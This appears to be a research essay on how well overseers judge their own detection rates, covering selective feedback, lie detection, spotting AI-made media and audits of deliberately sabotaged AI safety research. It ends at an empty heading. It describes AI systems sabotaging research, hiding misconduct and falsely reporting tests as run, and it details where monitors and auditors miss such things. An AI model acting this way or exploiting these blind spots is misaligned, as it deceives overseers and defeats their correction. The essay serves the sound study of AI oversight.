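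Complete feedback doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence either. Sieck and Arkes (2005), in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect*, asked people to judge whether prospective jurors supported physician-assisted suicide. Participants were highly overconfident, and learning the right answers as they went along didn't reduce this. Only an enhanced form of feedback comparing their confidence with their accuracy did. In *Improving medical residents’ self-assessment of their diagnostic accuracy*, which tested 69 residents, feedback had no effect on overall calibration, but it made residents less sure of diagnoses that were correct.

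Some of the overconfidence may not be real. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argue that much of the evidence for it comes from how psychologists choose questions and analyze the answers. In the standard experiment, people answer questions such as whether Finland or Zambia has more inhabitants, and say how sure they are on a scale from 50% to 100%. People usually look overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect.

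The ends of the scale alone can produce this pattern. Someone who gets half the answers right can't be underconfident on average, because the scale doesn't go below 50%, and someone who gets every answer right can't be overconfident. Random error in how people use the scale will therefore look like overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, even when people's private judgments are unbiased.

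Luck in the choice of questions has a similar effect. Suppose four groups are each 75% sure of their answers and would each get 75% right in the long run. If two of them happen to score 80% on a particular test and the other two 70%, the first two will look underconfident by 5 points and the others overconfident by 5, though all four are perfectly calibrated.

Juslin and colleagues also distinguish questions that represent a subject fairly from questions that researchers have selected. If researchers pick many questions on which the usual clues mislead, people who use those clues sensibly will seem overconfident. Juslin and colleagues reviewed the studies and found that difficulty didn't explain the whole difference in overconfidence between the two kinds of questions, although critics had argued that representative questions were just easier. The hard–easy effect nearly disappeared once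 they controlled for the ends of the scale and for the lucky and unlucky scores.

Fischhoff and Slovic's experiments are open to this objection, because the two researchers deliberately looked for tasks that people couldn't do. In two of the experiments, the tasks turned out to be learnable. People who had studied labeled handwriting samples could tell European from American writing 77% of the time and were 75% sure, so they were slightly underconfident.

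The objection is weaker against comparisons of two kinds of feedback on the same task, since both groups use the same scale. It still applies somewhat, because better feedback may make people more accurate, and higher accuracy by itself tends to shrink measured overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues also limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions. Their view fits selective feedback rather well. Juslin and Olsson also co-wrote *Constructivist Coding*, and in both papers people can go wrong because of the sample they get rather than bad reasoning from it.

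Scale limits also affect overseers' estimates of their own detection rates. Someone who catches 5% of bad behavior can underestimate that rate by at most 5 percentage points but overestimate it by as much as 95. If a study finds that the worst overseers overrate themselves the most, these limits may explain part of the result.

### Kind and wicked learning conditions

Hogarth later named the conditions under which people learn well or badly from experience. Gruning and Krueger explain that feedback in a "kind" environment is quick, accurate and easy to get, so a confident person is more likely to be right. In a "wicked" environment, feedback is noisy, late or hard to get, and confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

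Bridge is a kind environment, since players soon find out whether they made their contract. Sieck and Arkes cite a study by Gideon Keren in which expert players were extremely well calibrated about their chances, while less experienced players were overconfident. Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment is an early twentieth-century New York doctor who was famous for predicting which patients would get typhoid. His predictions kept coming true because he spread the disease by feeling patients' tongues without washing his hands in between.

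Daniel Kahneman had long studied the errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had studied skilled professionals such as firefighters. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. They warned that an expert's confidence doesn't show that either condition holds. They also noted that professionals can be expert in some parts of their job but not in others.

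An overseer's job may be divided in the same way. People who investigate flagged transcripts find out within hours or days which ones were bad, and they may become good at telling, but they get no feedback on the transcripts that nobody flagged. The cues may also change when a developer releases a new model, making even intuitions learned from feedback out of date.

### How monitoring differs from hiring

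Staff see outcomes only for the transcripts a monitor flags, much as an employer sees outcomes only for the people it hires. But the employer in Einhorn and Hogarth's example sees mostly successes, while a monitor looking for rare behavior may produce mostly false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 transcripts, only 40 of the 139 flags were right, so staff who investigate the flags get discouraging feedback about the monitor's precision and no feedback about the 60 cases it missed.

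Red-teamers can be in a position much more like the employer's. If any competent attack would succeed against 80% of the models they test, a mediocre red-teamer will succeed 80% of the time and may feel highly skilled.

The experiments suggest a more specific worry for monitoring than general overconfidence. Staff who see false alarms but no misses have good reason to raise the monitor's threshold. Suppose the monitor's suspicion scores follow bell curves, and staff raise the threshold until it flags 0.1% of acceptable transcripts instead of 1%. The monitor will now raise about 25 flags, of which about 15 are right. Precision rises from 29% to about 60%, and staff spend far less time on tedious work. The detection rate drops from 40% to about 15%, but the record of investigated flags doesn't show the drop.

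Staff who count every passed transcript as acceptable will also underestimate how common bad behavior is. At the original threshold, they would estimate 40 cases in 10,000 when there are 100. They would also think the monitor had judged 99.0% of transcripts correctly, when the true figure is 98.4%. An experimenter who compared confidence with accuracy over all the transcripts would find them overconfident by only 0.6 percentage points and might call them well calibrated. The experimenter would have to ask staff directly about the detection rate to find their much larger error about it.

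The experiments also leave out some difficulties of overseeing AI. The companies in Elwin and colleagues' task weren't trying to look unprofitable, whereas an AI system might hide what it is doing. Participants also made hundreds of decisions about common events, while an overseer may meet a serious case only once in many thousands of decisions.

Overseers do have one advantage over employers, who can't find out how a rejected applicant would have done. A transcript that the monitor passed usually stays in the log, where anyone with access can read it. Participants in *Living and Learning* corrected their false beliefs when their task was to learn and they hired more people. A monitoring team could do something similar by temporarily lowering the threshold and investigating the extra flags, although this would still miss any bad behavior that the monitor scores as harmless.

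## Studies of people telling lies and AI-made content from the genuine

Lie-detection experiments avoid the toupee fallacy because the researchers know who lied. They have some people lie and others tell the truth, show the statements to judges, and count every mistake, including the lies the judges believed.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments from 206 documents in which a total of 24,483 people judged whether strangers were lying. The judges had no training or equipment, and they saw or heard each stranger only briefly. They classified 54% of the statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognized 47% of the lies (the detection rate) and mistook 39% of the truths for lies (the false alarm rate).

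The judges believed more than half of the lies, partly because people tend to believe what they hear. This truth bias makes accuracy depend on how many of the statements are lies. Experimenters nearly always use equal numbers of lies and truths, and *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes Bond and DePaulo's data with this in mind. If only one statement in ten were a lie and the judges behaved as before, their accuracy would rise to about 60%, but they would still miss 53% of the lies.

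Bond and DePaulo think people look for the wrong signs of lying. People in many countries expect liars to fidget and avoid eye contact, as if every liar felt ashamed. Most lies are small and cause the liar little anxiety, while a truthful person may look tense when a lot depends on being believed. Bond and DePaulo also summarize explanations for why people miss lies from Paul Ekman, a psychologist who studied the signs of deceit. These include inadequate feedback from errors and an upbringing that teaches people to overlook lies.

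Confidence is a poor guide to who is good at detecting lies. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) combined 18 samples and found an average correlation of 0.04 between judges' accuracy and their confidence, which isn't significantly different from zero. If judges hardly differ in skill, a low correlation is partly to be expected, because most of the variation in their scores is then luck, which confidence can't predict. The correlation also compares judges with each other, so it doesn't show whether a given judge is right more often on the answers they feel surest of, as anyone with some skill should be.

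DePaulo and colleagues found that more confident judges tended to believe more of the statements, whether or not they were true. People who believe more statements usually miss more lies, so high confidence in these experiments was, if anything, a sign of detecting fewer lies.

### What police training and experience change

Police detectives question suspects for a living, but in *He's guilty!* (Meissner and Kassin, 2002), neither training nor experience improved people's ability to tell lies from truths. Both did appear to make people more likely to answer "lie."

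Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) describe the experiments behind this conclusion. Researchers filmed interviews with suspects in mock crimes, some of whom lied when they denied involvement. Observers trained in the Reid technique, a police interrogation method that includes advice on spotting deception, were less accurate than untrained observers but more confident. Meissner and Kassin then showed the tapes to experienced detectives, who were no more accurate than students but were more confident and more often judged truthful suspects to be lying.

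Selective feedback could easily produce this confidence. Interrogators first hold a neutral interview to decide whether a suspect is guilty, sometimes based only on a hunch, and then interrogate the people they think are guilty. Kassin reports that when he raises the risk of false confessions with investigators, they most often answer, "I do not interrogate innocent people." An investigator who believes this will treat each confession as proof that the hunch was right, and will seldom hear more about the suspects who were released.

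But the observers with Reid training were also more confident, and their confidence can't have come from years of casework. Training alone seems to be enough to raise confidence, so the detectives' confidence doesn't show how the feedback they received affected them.

The bias also runs in a different direction than in the hiring experiments, where people with selective feedback often became more reluctant to select. Those people saw their bad selections, but a detective who suspects an innocent person may never learn of the mistake, especially if the person confesses. When overseers learn of neither their false alarms nor their misses, experience gives them little reason to become less suspicious.

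### How often people recognize AI-made content

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-made content from human-made content. In 17 of them, with 2,285 participants, the researchers concluded that people couldn't reliably beat chance. In six, with 916 participants, they concluded that people could. In the other seven, they drew no clear conclusion. Accuracy ranged from 28%, for 20 language instructors judging translations, to 100%, for two expert poets who both picked out the AI's poem.

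Voices were the easiest to judge and text the hardest. Ramos extracted 34 estimates of accuracy and found that all three for voices were significantly above 50%, as were three of the seven for images and two of the 24 for text.

This count probably makes people look worse than they are. Ramos based the margins of error on the number of people in each study, regardless of how many items each person judged, so two people who got every answer right would not count as better than chance. Two raters of application statements for a physical therapy program scored 97% and 99%, and their scores are among the estimates that didn't count as better than chance. The review is good evidence that most people judge AI text poorly, but it can't rule out that a few do it very well.

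Expertise in the subject didn't help much. Surgeons reviewing manuscripts in their own field correctly identified whether a human or an AI had written them 54% of the time, and people who read medical school applications did so 56% of the time. University lecturers recognized 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones. In several of the studies, evaluators preferred the AI's documents to the human ones, so looking for bad writing would have been a poor way to spot AI.

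Accuracy also depended heavily on which system made the fakes. In one study of photorealistic images, 104 adults recognized about 64% of the AI-made ones overall, but only 29% of those from the generator FLUX.1-dev. Someone who had practised only on the other generators' images could understandably overestimate how many of FLUX.1-dev's they would catch.

In most of these experiments, participants are told to look for AI, unlike people in everyday life. In one small study, women chatted with a partner that was sometimes a person and sometimes an AI. Those who knew beforehand that it might be an AI identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who didn't. In an early field test at the University of Reading, Scarfe and colleagues (2024) submitted AI-written exam answers to markers who didn't know about the experiment, and almost none were flagged. Some markers may have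 suspected cheating but not reported it, since cheating of this kind is hard to prove. Either way, the university would have had no record of it.

### How sure people are, and how sure they should be

In 2021, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra reported that people can't detect deepfakes but think they can. Deepfakes are videos in which AI has altered or invented someone's face or voice. AI video has improved so much since then that the paper is now mainly of historical interest, but researchers have studied the same question in more recent experiments.

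Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, showed deepfakes and real videos to 110 people recruited online, told them the right answers, and then showed them the same videos again. Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Sure Enough to Share?*, tested 973 American adults on silent clips of everyday scenes, such as people cooking. The fakes came from recent generators, including Sora 2 and Veo 3. The table compares their results with those of the fake-review experiment on 288 adults in the UK.

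| Experiment | Share of fakes | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* | 25 of 50 reviews | 50.8% | 67.0% | Not significant |
| Hashmi and colleagues, first set of videos | 20 of 40 | 65.6% | 77.6% | 0.36 |
| Hashmi and colleagues, second set | 20 of 40 | 63.8% | 76.7% | 0.09, not significant |
| Xue and colleagues | 9 of 18 videos | 62.5% | 61.9% | About 0.13 |

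The accuracy figures for Hashmi and colleagues are averages across both viewings. For Xue and colleagues, stated confidence is the share of videos that participants expected, before starting, to get right, and the correlation is inferred from the published standard deviations.

Average confidence exceeded average accuracy by 12 to 16 percentage points in the first three rows and not at all in the fourth. The American participants had presumably been seeing AI videos online for months or years, with nobody telling them which ones they had missed. If such experience reliably made people overestimate themselves, these participants should have expected to do better than they did, but on average they did not. Their average certainty when rating individual videos, 63.7%, was also well calibrated. However, they overrated themselves relative to other people by about 13 percentile points.

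The match between expectation and accuracy may be partly a coincidence, though, because of the hard–easy effect. Someone who expects a score between chance and perfect will look well calibrated on a moderately hard test and overconfident on one as hard as the test in the review experiment. If AI video keeps getting more realistic, people will have to lower their expectations to stay as well calibrated.

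Xue and colleagues also divided participants into quarters by their scores. The lowest quarter got 45% right after expecting 59%, and the highest got 82% right after expecting 64%. Luck can explain much of this pattern, so it isn't strong evidence that unskilled people don't know they are unskilled. With only 18 videos each, equally skilled people's scores would have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual standard deviation was about 14. Luck therefore accounts for roughly two thirds of the variance, and many people in the lowest quarter were probably just unlucky. Luck also hides part of any real link between expectation and skill. Correcting for it would raise the correlation from about 0.13 to perhaps 0.24, which is still weak.

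The experiment by Hashmi and colleagues is more relevant to feedback, because its participants learned about their misses. Between the first and second viewings, their miss rate fell from 49% to 39% on the first set of videos and from 53% to 39% on the second. Their false alarm rates hardly changed. The gains were modest given that participants had already seen the answer to every video. On the first set, they corrected 44% of their earlier mistakes but also changed 18% of their correct answers to wrong ones.

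Everyone did the two sets in the same order, so by the end of the second set each participant had been told the right answer for at least 80 videos. Their confidence was about as high as after the first set, and it exceeded their accuracy by about as much. This suggests that overconfidence can persist despite feedback on misses, but Hashmi and colleagues asked about confidence only once per set, after both viewings, so nobody knows whether participants started out even more confident. Participants may also have been thinking of their second viewing, when they did better. Their confidence exceeded their accuracy on that viewing by about 9 or 10 points.

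People don't seem much less confident when a fake fools them. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, Chen and Goh (2026) had 195 people aged 21 to 40 judge two real videos and two deepfakes of public figures. They recognized 79% of the real videos and 72% of the deepfakes, but their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.57 for the real videos and 3.56 for the deepfakes. Their calibration error was larger for deepfakes (0.32) than for real videos (0.24), but this measure is hard to interpret with only two videos of each kind per person, because even a perfectly calibrated person would usually score well above zero.

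Xue and colleagues found that overconfident participants were slightly more inclined to call videos human-made, a tendency in the same direction as the lie-detection research. If overseers of AI systems are similar, asking them to recheck only the passed cases they felt unsure about would leave many of their misses undetected.

### Readers who can tell

The strongest evidence that some people are skilled at detecting AI writing comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), in which a vote of five readers misjudged only one of 300 articles. Half came from American publications such as the *New York Times*, and the other half were AI-generated with the same headlines.

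Russell and colleagues began with five freelancers of varied backgrounds. Four of them rarely or never used language models for writing, and they did little better than guessing, flagging 57% of the AI articles but also about 52% of the human ones. The fifth, who edited AI text every day, was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth's, and all of them did well. On the first batch of articles, these five frequent users caught 93% of the AI articles on average and flagged 3% of the human ones. This is stronger evidence than if the study had picked the five best scorers from a crowd, because some of those would have scored well by luck.

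The two groups of readers differed far less in confidence than in accuracy. The frequent users rated their confidence at 4.39 out of 5 and were right about 95% of the time, while the others rated theirs at 4.03 and were right about 52% of the time. How sure the readers sounded would therefore have been little help in choosing between them.

The frequent users noticed when the task got harder. Their average confidence fell to 4.21 when the articles came from o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. For the last batch, Russell and colleagues gave o1-pro a guide to the clues the readers used and told it to avoid them. The readers gave 15% of their judgments in that batch the lowest confidence rating, but the vote was still right about all 60 articles.

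The vote masks the failure of one of the five readers, who caught 87% of the AI articles in the first batch but only 17% of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of those written to evade detection. This reader had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro used both. Russell and colleagues never told the readers which answers were wrong, so this reader could not find out. An overseer working alone could fail in the same way whenever a developer releases a new model.

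Other evidence suggests that these five readers aren't unique. Liam Dugan, who studies AI-generated content at the University of Pennsylvania, told WHYY that his own research also found people who detect AI text fairly accurately, and they too seem to be frequent users of AI models. But Russell and colleagues tested only nine people, on models from 2024, so their result doesn't establish how many frequent users have the skill or whether it works on models from late 2026.

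### A community that sometimes gets the answer

Members of the Reddit community r/RealOrAI judge together whether pictures, videos and recordings are real. In some posts, the submitter already knows the answer and challenges the others to guess. A bot summarizes the community's opinion after 12 hours and publishes the answer if the submitter has supplied it. In *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May*, Elmas (2026) analyzed 285 of these challenges, 119 of which used AI-made media.

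The community was right 72% of the time, compared with 58% if it had called every post real. It caught 80% of the AI posts, a higher detection rate than in most of the experiments above, but it also flagged 33% of the real ones. These figures depend on submitters having told the truth about which posts were AI-made, and people who set a challenge probably don't choose typical cases.

Discussion may help, but the evidence is thin. Individual commenters who explained their reasoning were right 66% of the time. When at least four of them commented on the same post, the majority was right 85% of the time, but there were only 27 such posts. On the 20 posts with exactly three, the majority was right 45% of the time, mostly because two suspicious commenters outvoted a correct one.

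Over about a year, the odds that the community would label a real post as AI rose by roughly 16% a month. Members may also have caught more of the AI posts, but their overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Like the detectives, they seem to have become more suspicious without getting better at telling real posts from AI ones.

This is weaker evidence than it first seems against the idea that feedback keeps judgment accurate. The bot publishes answers regardless of how the community voted, but it seldom has an answer to publish. Elmas found a confirmed label for 329 of the 7,342 posts the community received after the bot arrived, fewer than one in 20. In most of the others, the submitter didn't know the answer and was asking for help. Members who call those posts AI usually never learn whether they were right.

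### Better feedback or better cues

The frequent users of AI writing tools had probably received better feedback than most people long before the study, since most other readers have only their own guesses to learn from. Someone who asks a language model for a draft and then edits it knows that an AI wrote it without having to notice anything suspicious, so their experience includes convincing passages as well as clumsy ones.

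Many of the less experienced readers' theories about AI writing were wrong, and everyday reading would not have corrected them. These readers took unusual words in general as a sign of AI, whereas the frequent users knew which words the models overused. The less experienced readers also thought people were more likely than AI to write grammatically, when the opposite is true. They attributed neutral prose to AI, so they flagged a lot of ordinary journalism.

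The study also suggests that most of what people learn from labeled experience with some models can carry over to another. None of the text in the first batch came from Claude, Anthropic's model, and four of the five frequent users had never used it. Three of those four each caught at least 97% of Claude's articles. The fourth caught 80%, down from 97% in the first batch, and mistook 30% of the human articles for AI writing. This reader relied more than the others on particular words and didn't know the ones Claude often used.

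Experience can't help people spot AI-written text if the text lacks telltale cues. In the fake-review experiment, familiarity with language models was not significantly related to accuracy. The reviews were mostly a few sentences long, and the researchers had told the AI to include typos and slang, while the articles that Russell and colleagues used could run to nearly 1,000 words. The experiment also measured familiarity loosely, on a scale from never having used a language model to using one professionally, which may have hidden a few skilled people.

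Lacking a good cue, the study's participants tended to call a review fake if it gave the product a high rating. They were therefore most likely to catch a fake, and most likely to mistake a real review for one, when the rating was high. Overall, they caught only 36% of the fakes.

So the frequent users seem to have had both conditions that Kahneman and Klein ask for, reliable cues and the feedback to learn them. No experiment here separates the effects of the two. That would require giving two groups of beginners the same AI texts to study, with labels for only one group, and then testing both. People who choose to edit AI text for a living might also have been unusually careful readers already.

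### From spotting authorship to spotting misconduct

None of these experiments on AI-made content asked people what share of the fakes they catch, which is the question that matters most for an overseer. Some asked how sure people were of each answer, and others asked about their performance as a whole. Overall accuracy can be much higher than the share of fakes caught when people judge most of what they see to be genuine. In the review experiment, average confidence exceeded overall accuracy by 16 percentage points. If the participants had believed that they caught 67% of the fakes, they would have overestimated their detection rate by 31 points, but the experiment didn't ask whether they believed this.

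The experiments also can't show whether unseen misses caused the overconfidence they found. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign people to learn the answer for every item or only for the items they flagged, and compare how many fakes each group thought it had caught. Hashmi and colleagues gave every participant full feedback, and participants in the fake-review experiment got none. The frequent users' good judgment fits the theory that unseen misses cause overconfidence, and the realistic expectations of Xue and colleagues' participants count somewhat against it, but neither result isolates the cause.

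Even the results of a direct test on AI-made content might not apply to AI oversight. A reader can often recognize an AI's writing by habits that appear in nearly everything it writes, such as frequent use of certain words, but misconduct may have no style of its own. A coding agent that claims to have run tests it never ran can report this in the same tone as an agent that ran them. Both reports are obviously by an AI, so skill at recognizing AI authorship doesn't help to tell them apart.

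Lie detection is closer to the overseer's task, since a false report is a kind of lie, but judges in the experiments had to decide from a stranger's words and manner, usually with nothing to check them against. An overseer can often compare what a model says with a log of what it did. Members of r/RealOrAI sometimes check outside evidence too. Only 4% of the individual comments that gave reasons traced an item to its source, but 21% of the bot's summaries of discussions mentioned such a check, and Elmas suggests that one member who finds the original can settle the question for everyone.

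Overseers who want to learn what misconduct looks like also lack the advantage that probably made the frequent users so good at spotting AI-written text. Those users knew which text an AI had written because they had asked for it. Bad behavior in ordinary use comes without a label, so to get labeled examples that include the ones they would have missed, overseers need someone else to plant the bad behavior on purpose.

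## Tests that plant known flaws in a piece of work

If a tester puts ten errors into a document and a reader reports three of them, the tester knows that the reader missed seven. In ordinary reviewing, people rarely know how many errors were missed, because nobody knows how many the document had to begin with. Planting flaws removes the selection problem because the tester learns of every miss and every catch (*r* = 1 in the earlier formula). The measured detection rate is therefore accurate, at least for the planted flaws.

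Planting flaws in documents lets a tester count how many flawed documents readers miss. But a reader who called every document flawed would miss none, so to count false alarms, the tester must also hand out documents with nothing planted in them. To measure overconfidence, the tester must ask readers how sure they are. The early tests, on people who review papers for medical journals, counted only the errors found.

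### Journal reviewers and inserted errors

Godlee and colleagues (1998), in *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, tested whether peer reviewers do better work when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. They took a paper that a weekly medical journal had accepted and, with its authors' permission, added eight weaknesses. According to a summary in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts* (1997), they sent the altered paper to 420 reviewers and received 221 reports. The median reviewer commented on two of the eight weaknesses, and nobody commented on more than five.

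Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring signatures made a significant difference. Four of the five groups of reviewers knew they were in a study, and their results didn't differ significantly from those of the fifth, which received the paper in the journal's usual way. So knowing about the study probably didn't cause the low score.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger test with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. The researchers inserted nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and planned to send all three to every reviewer. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors (29%) in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

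Two of the three groups were trained after the first paper, either face to face or with a self-taught package, and the training helped only slightly. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of the evidence up to April 2022, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 out of nine errors, while untrained reviewers found 2.7. Cochrane has low confidence in this result, which comes from a single trial. ASAPbio, an organization that works on scientific publishing, notes in its summary of the *BMJ* research that the benefit was no longer apparent six months later.

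Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejecting the paper, which was reasonable because all the test papers had serious errors. But without sound papers for comparison, it's unclear whether training made reviewers more discerning or just harsher. The police training described earlier seems to have made people more suspicious without making them more accurate.

A reviewer may also see an error and not mention it. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, reviewed a *BMJ* paper with eight inserted errors without knowing it was a test. She wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors the paper would probably never be publishable, and offered to look more closely if they wanted, but they never asked. She suspects that many other reviewers did the same, in which case reviewers notice more errors than the experiments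 show.

Some reviewers probably stopped listing errors once they had grounds for rejection, but this doesn't fit the overall pattern well. If it had happened often, reviewers who rejected a paper should have listed relatively few errors, yet Schroter and colleagues found that they listed more than reviewers who didn't. The error reviewers found most often was biased randomization, an unfair way of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with less than 40% of the others. Reviewers who let a paper through had little reason to leave out an error this serious, so most of them had probably missed it.

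These experiments measured reviewers' skill at finding errors, but nobody asked the reviewers how many they thought they had found. The results still show why an editor might overrate a reviewer. A report with three sound criticisms looks like careful work, and without the list of planted errors, the editor can't tell that the reviewer missed six others.

In 2024 OpenAI used the same method on software. It had people insert bugs into code written by ChatGPT, and found that AI models trained to criticize code caught more of the bugs than people paid to review it. Those models are now long out of date, but the test was an early use of planted flaws to compare human and AI overseers.

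### Auditing sabotaged research

AI companies increasingly use AI systems to do research, including AI safety research, which a dishonest system could corrupt. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether auditors would notice. A human expert, standing in for the dishonest AI, carried out ten new AI safety projects honestly, then repeated nine of them with the aim of reaching a wrong main conclusion. The expert sabotaged three of the nine a second time, which made 10 honest and 12 sabotaged records in total. Each record included a final report, the code and a log of the work.

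The sabotaged records contained 33 planted flaws. Shenoy and colleagues classed 17 as major, meaning they would seriously distort the main conclusion if left uncorrected, and 16 as minor.

Twenty-five auditors with varying experience in machine learning completed 104 audits, 55 of them on sabotaged records. They knew that each record had a 50% chance of being sabotaged. They had 90 minutes of working time per audit, and most had two audits of the same record already written by an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8. They could also use other AI tools and run as many experiments as they liked. At the end of each audit, they gave a probability that the record was sabotaged and made five specific guesses about what was wrong, stating how sure they were of each.

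Auditors gave sabotaged records a median 54% probability of sabotage, and honest ones 40%. The AUROC was 0.59, meaning that auditors were more suspicious of a sabotaged record than an honest one only 59% of the time. The 95% interval runs from 0.37 to 0.77, which includes both guessing (0.5) and moderate skill. The AUROC was 0.51 for the suspicions auditors recorded after 30 minutes, but the later improvement could easily be due to chance.

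Identifying the flaws was harder still. Auditors had 155 chances to identify a flaw, counting each flaw once for every auditor who faced it. They fully identified the flaw 27 times (17%), partly identified it 14 times (9%) and missed it 114 times (74%). In 32 of the 55 audits of sabotaged records, the auditor didn't even partly identify a major flaw.

Auditors could find one serious flaw and still miss others. One record had three major flaws and three minor ones. Four of its five auditors fully identified the same major flaw, and the fifth partly identified it, but none found either of the other two major flaws. Each auditor had to make five guesses, so they couldn't stop after finding one flaw, as a journal reviewer can. A team that had only these five reports might well conclude that its auditors were excellent, because they all agreed on a real flaw.

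The auditors also tended to miss the same flaws. Human auditors never even partly identified 16 of the 33 flaws, although three to six people examined each record. If every flaw had been equally easy to find, auditors with the same average success would together have missed only about 8. With half credit for partial identifications, the average score rose from 22% for one auditor to 34% when Shenoy and colleagues combined two auditors' reports, and to 47% when they combined all the human reports on each record. But a team could reach these combined scores only if someone could tell the right guesses from the wrong ones.

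Auditors were hardly more suspicious of the more damaging sabotage. Shenoy and colleagues had AI models rate how far each sabotaged report's conclusions departed from those of the honest version. Across the 12 sabotaged records, this rating had almost no correlation with how suspicious the auditors were (0.10). Surprising results would also have been an unreliable warning, because honest research often surprised people too. When researchers tried to predict the outcomes of six of the honest projects in advance, only about 40% of their answers were fully correct.

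### How sure the auditors were

Shenoy and colleagues measured the accuracy of the auditors' probabilities with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the probability of sabotage an auditor gives and the truth, which counts as 1 if the record was sabotaged and 0 if it was honest. Lower scores are better. An auditor who gives an 80% probability of sabotage scores 0.04 if the record was sabotaged and 0.64 if it was honest, so confident errors raise the score sharply. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.250 without reading anything.

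The auditors' average Brier score was 0.283 after 30 minutes, 0.267 after 60 and 0.264 after 90. Their final answers therefore scored slightly worse than always saying 50%, even though they had some ability to rank sabotaged records above honest ones. Both can be true because the AUROC depends only on the order of the answers, while the Brier score also depends on how extreme they are.

A Brier score above 0.250 is a sign of overconfidence. If an auditor is calibrated, a fraction *p* of the records they rate at probability *p* are sabotaged, and their expected score on those records is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is never more than 0.25. So a calibrated auditor might score above 0.250 through bad luck, but not on average over many audits. The excess was small, however, and with skill this low, even perfect calibration would have lowered the score only to about 0.24.

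In 45 audits, the auditor was at least about 70% sure whether the record had been sabotaged, and was right in 25 of them, or 56%. In 22 of these audits, the auditor put the probability of sabotage at about 70% or more, and 12 of the records were sabotaged. In the other 23, the auditor put it below about 30%, and 10 were sabotaged. This suggests that auditors who took a firm view were overconfident, but the numbers are small and many of the audits came from the same people.

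Errors matter most for oversight when the auditor thinks sabotage is unlikely. An auditor who gives a record a 20% chance of sabotage has more or less passed it, but 10 of the 23 records that auditors trusted this much were sabotaged.

Still, the typical auditor was not wildly overconfident. The medians of 54% and 40% show weak discrimination, but both are close to 50%, which is about right for people who can't tell the difference. The auditors were also fairly modest about particular flaws. Of the 259 guesses about sabotaged records that came with a stated confidence, 64 (about 25%) matched a planted flaw. The median confidence was 30% for the guesses that matched and 20% for those that didn't. The auditors were about as sure of these guesses as they should have been, although their confidence did little to distinguish the right ones from the wrong ones.

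Some auditors were not confident enough. In another record, one of three auditors fully identified the major flaw but still put the probability of sabotage below 50%. If that auditor had worked for an AI company and reported only an overall verdict, the company might have accepted the research as honest.

After each audit, auditors learned whether the record was sabotaged and what the planted flaws were. This is much better feedback than most overseers get, yet neither their success at finding major flaws nor their Brier scores clearly improved with practice. This is weak evidence that feedback doesn't help, because nobody did more than ten audits, many did only a few, and each record was different. In the earlier feedback experiments, people often made hundreds of decisions. It does suggest that a short course of practice on planted flaws might not be enough to make auditors good at this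 task.

The study also can't show what selective feedback would have done, because no group of auditors learned only about the records they had flagged. Nobody asked the auditors what share of the flaws they thought they had found. If they had claimed to find half, they would have been badly overconfident about their detection rate, even if they had judged the probabilities for each record well.

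### What a flag would be worth if sabotage were rare

About half of the records in the test were sabotaged, but an AI company would hope for a far lower rate. Shenoy and colleagues calculated what would happen if only 1% of records were sabotaged and auditors flagged each kind of record, sabotaged or honest, as often as they did in the test. The table shows the results for three thresholds.

| Probability of sabotage needed for a flag | Flags in 55 audits of sabotaged records | Flags in 49 audits of honest records | Precision in the test | Precision if 1% of records were sabotaged |
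|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 45 (82%) | 36 (73%) | 56% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 30 (55%) | 17 (35%) | 64% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 12 (22%) | 10 (20%) | 55% | 1.1% |

At the 50% threshold, auditors checking 10,000 records, 100 of them sabotaged, would correctly flag about 55 of the sabotaged records and wrongly flag about 3,435 of the 9,900 honest ones. About 1.6% of the flagged records would be sabotaged, only slightly more than the 1% expected in a random sample.

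For the hypothetical monitor in the earlier sections, a stricter threshold raised precision but caused more misses. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% didn't help these auditors, because they reported suspicion of at least 70% for honest records almost as often as for sabotaged ones. Only two audits reached 90%. Both were of sabotaged records, but two cases are far too few to show that such strong suspicion is reliable.

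The figure of 1.6% isn't a forecast, because auditors who expected 1% of records to be sabotaged would surely flag fewer records. That would reduce both false alarms and catches, and nobody has measured by how much.

### AI auditors on the same records

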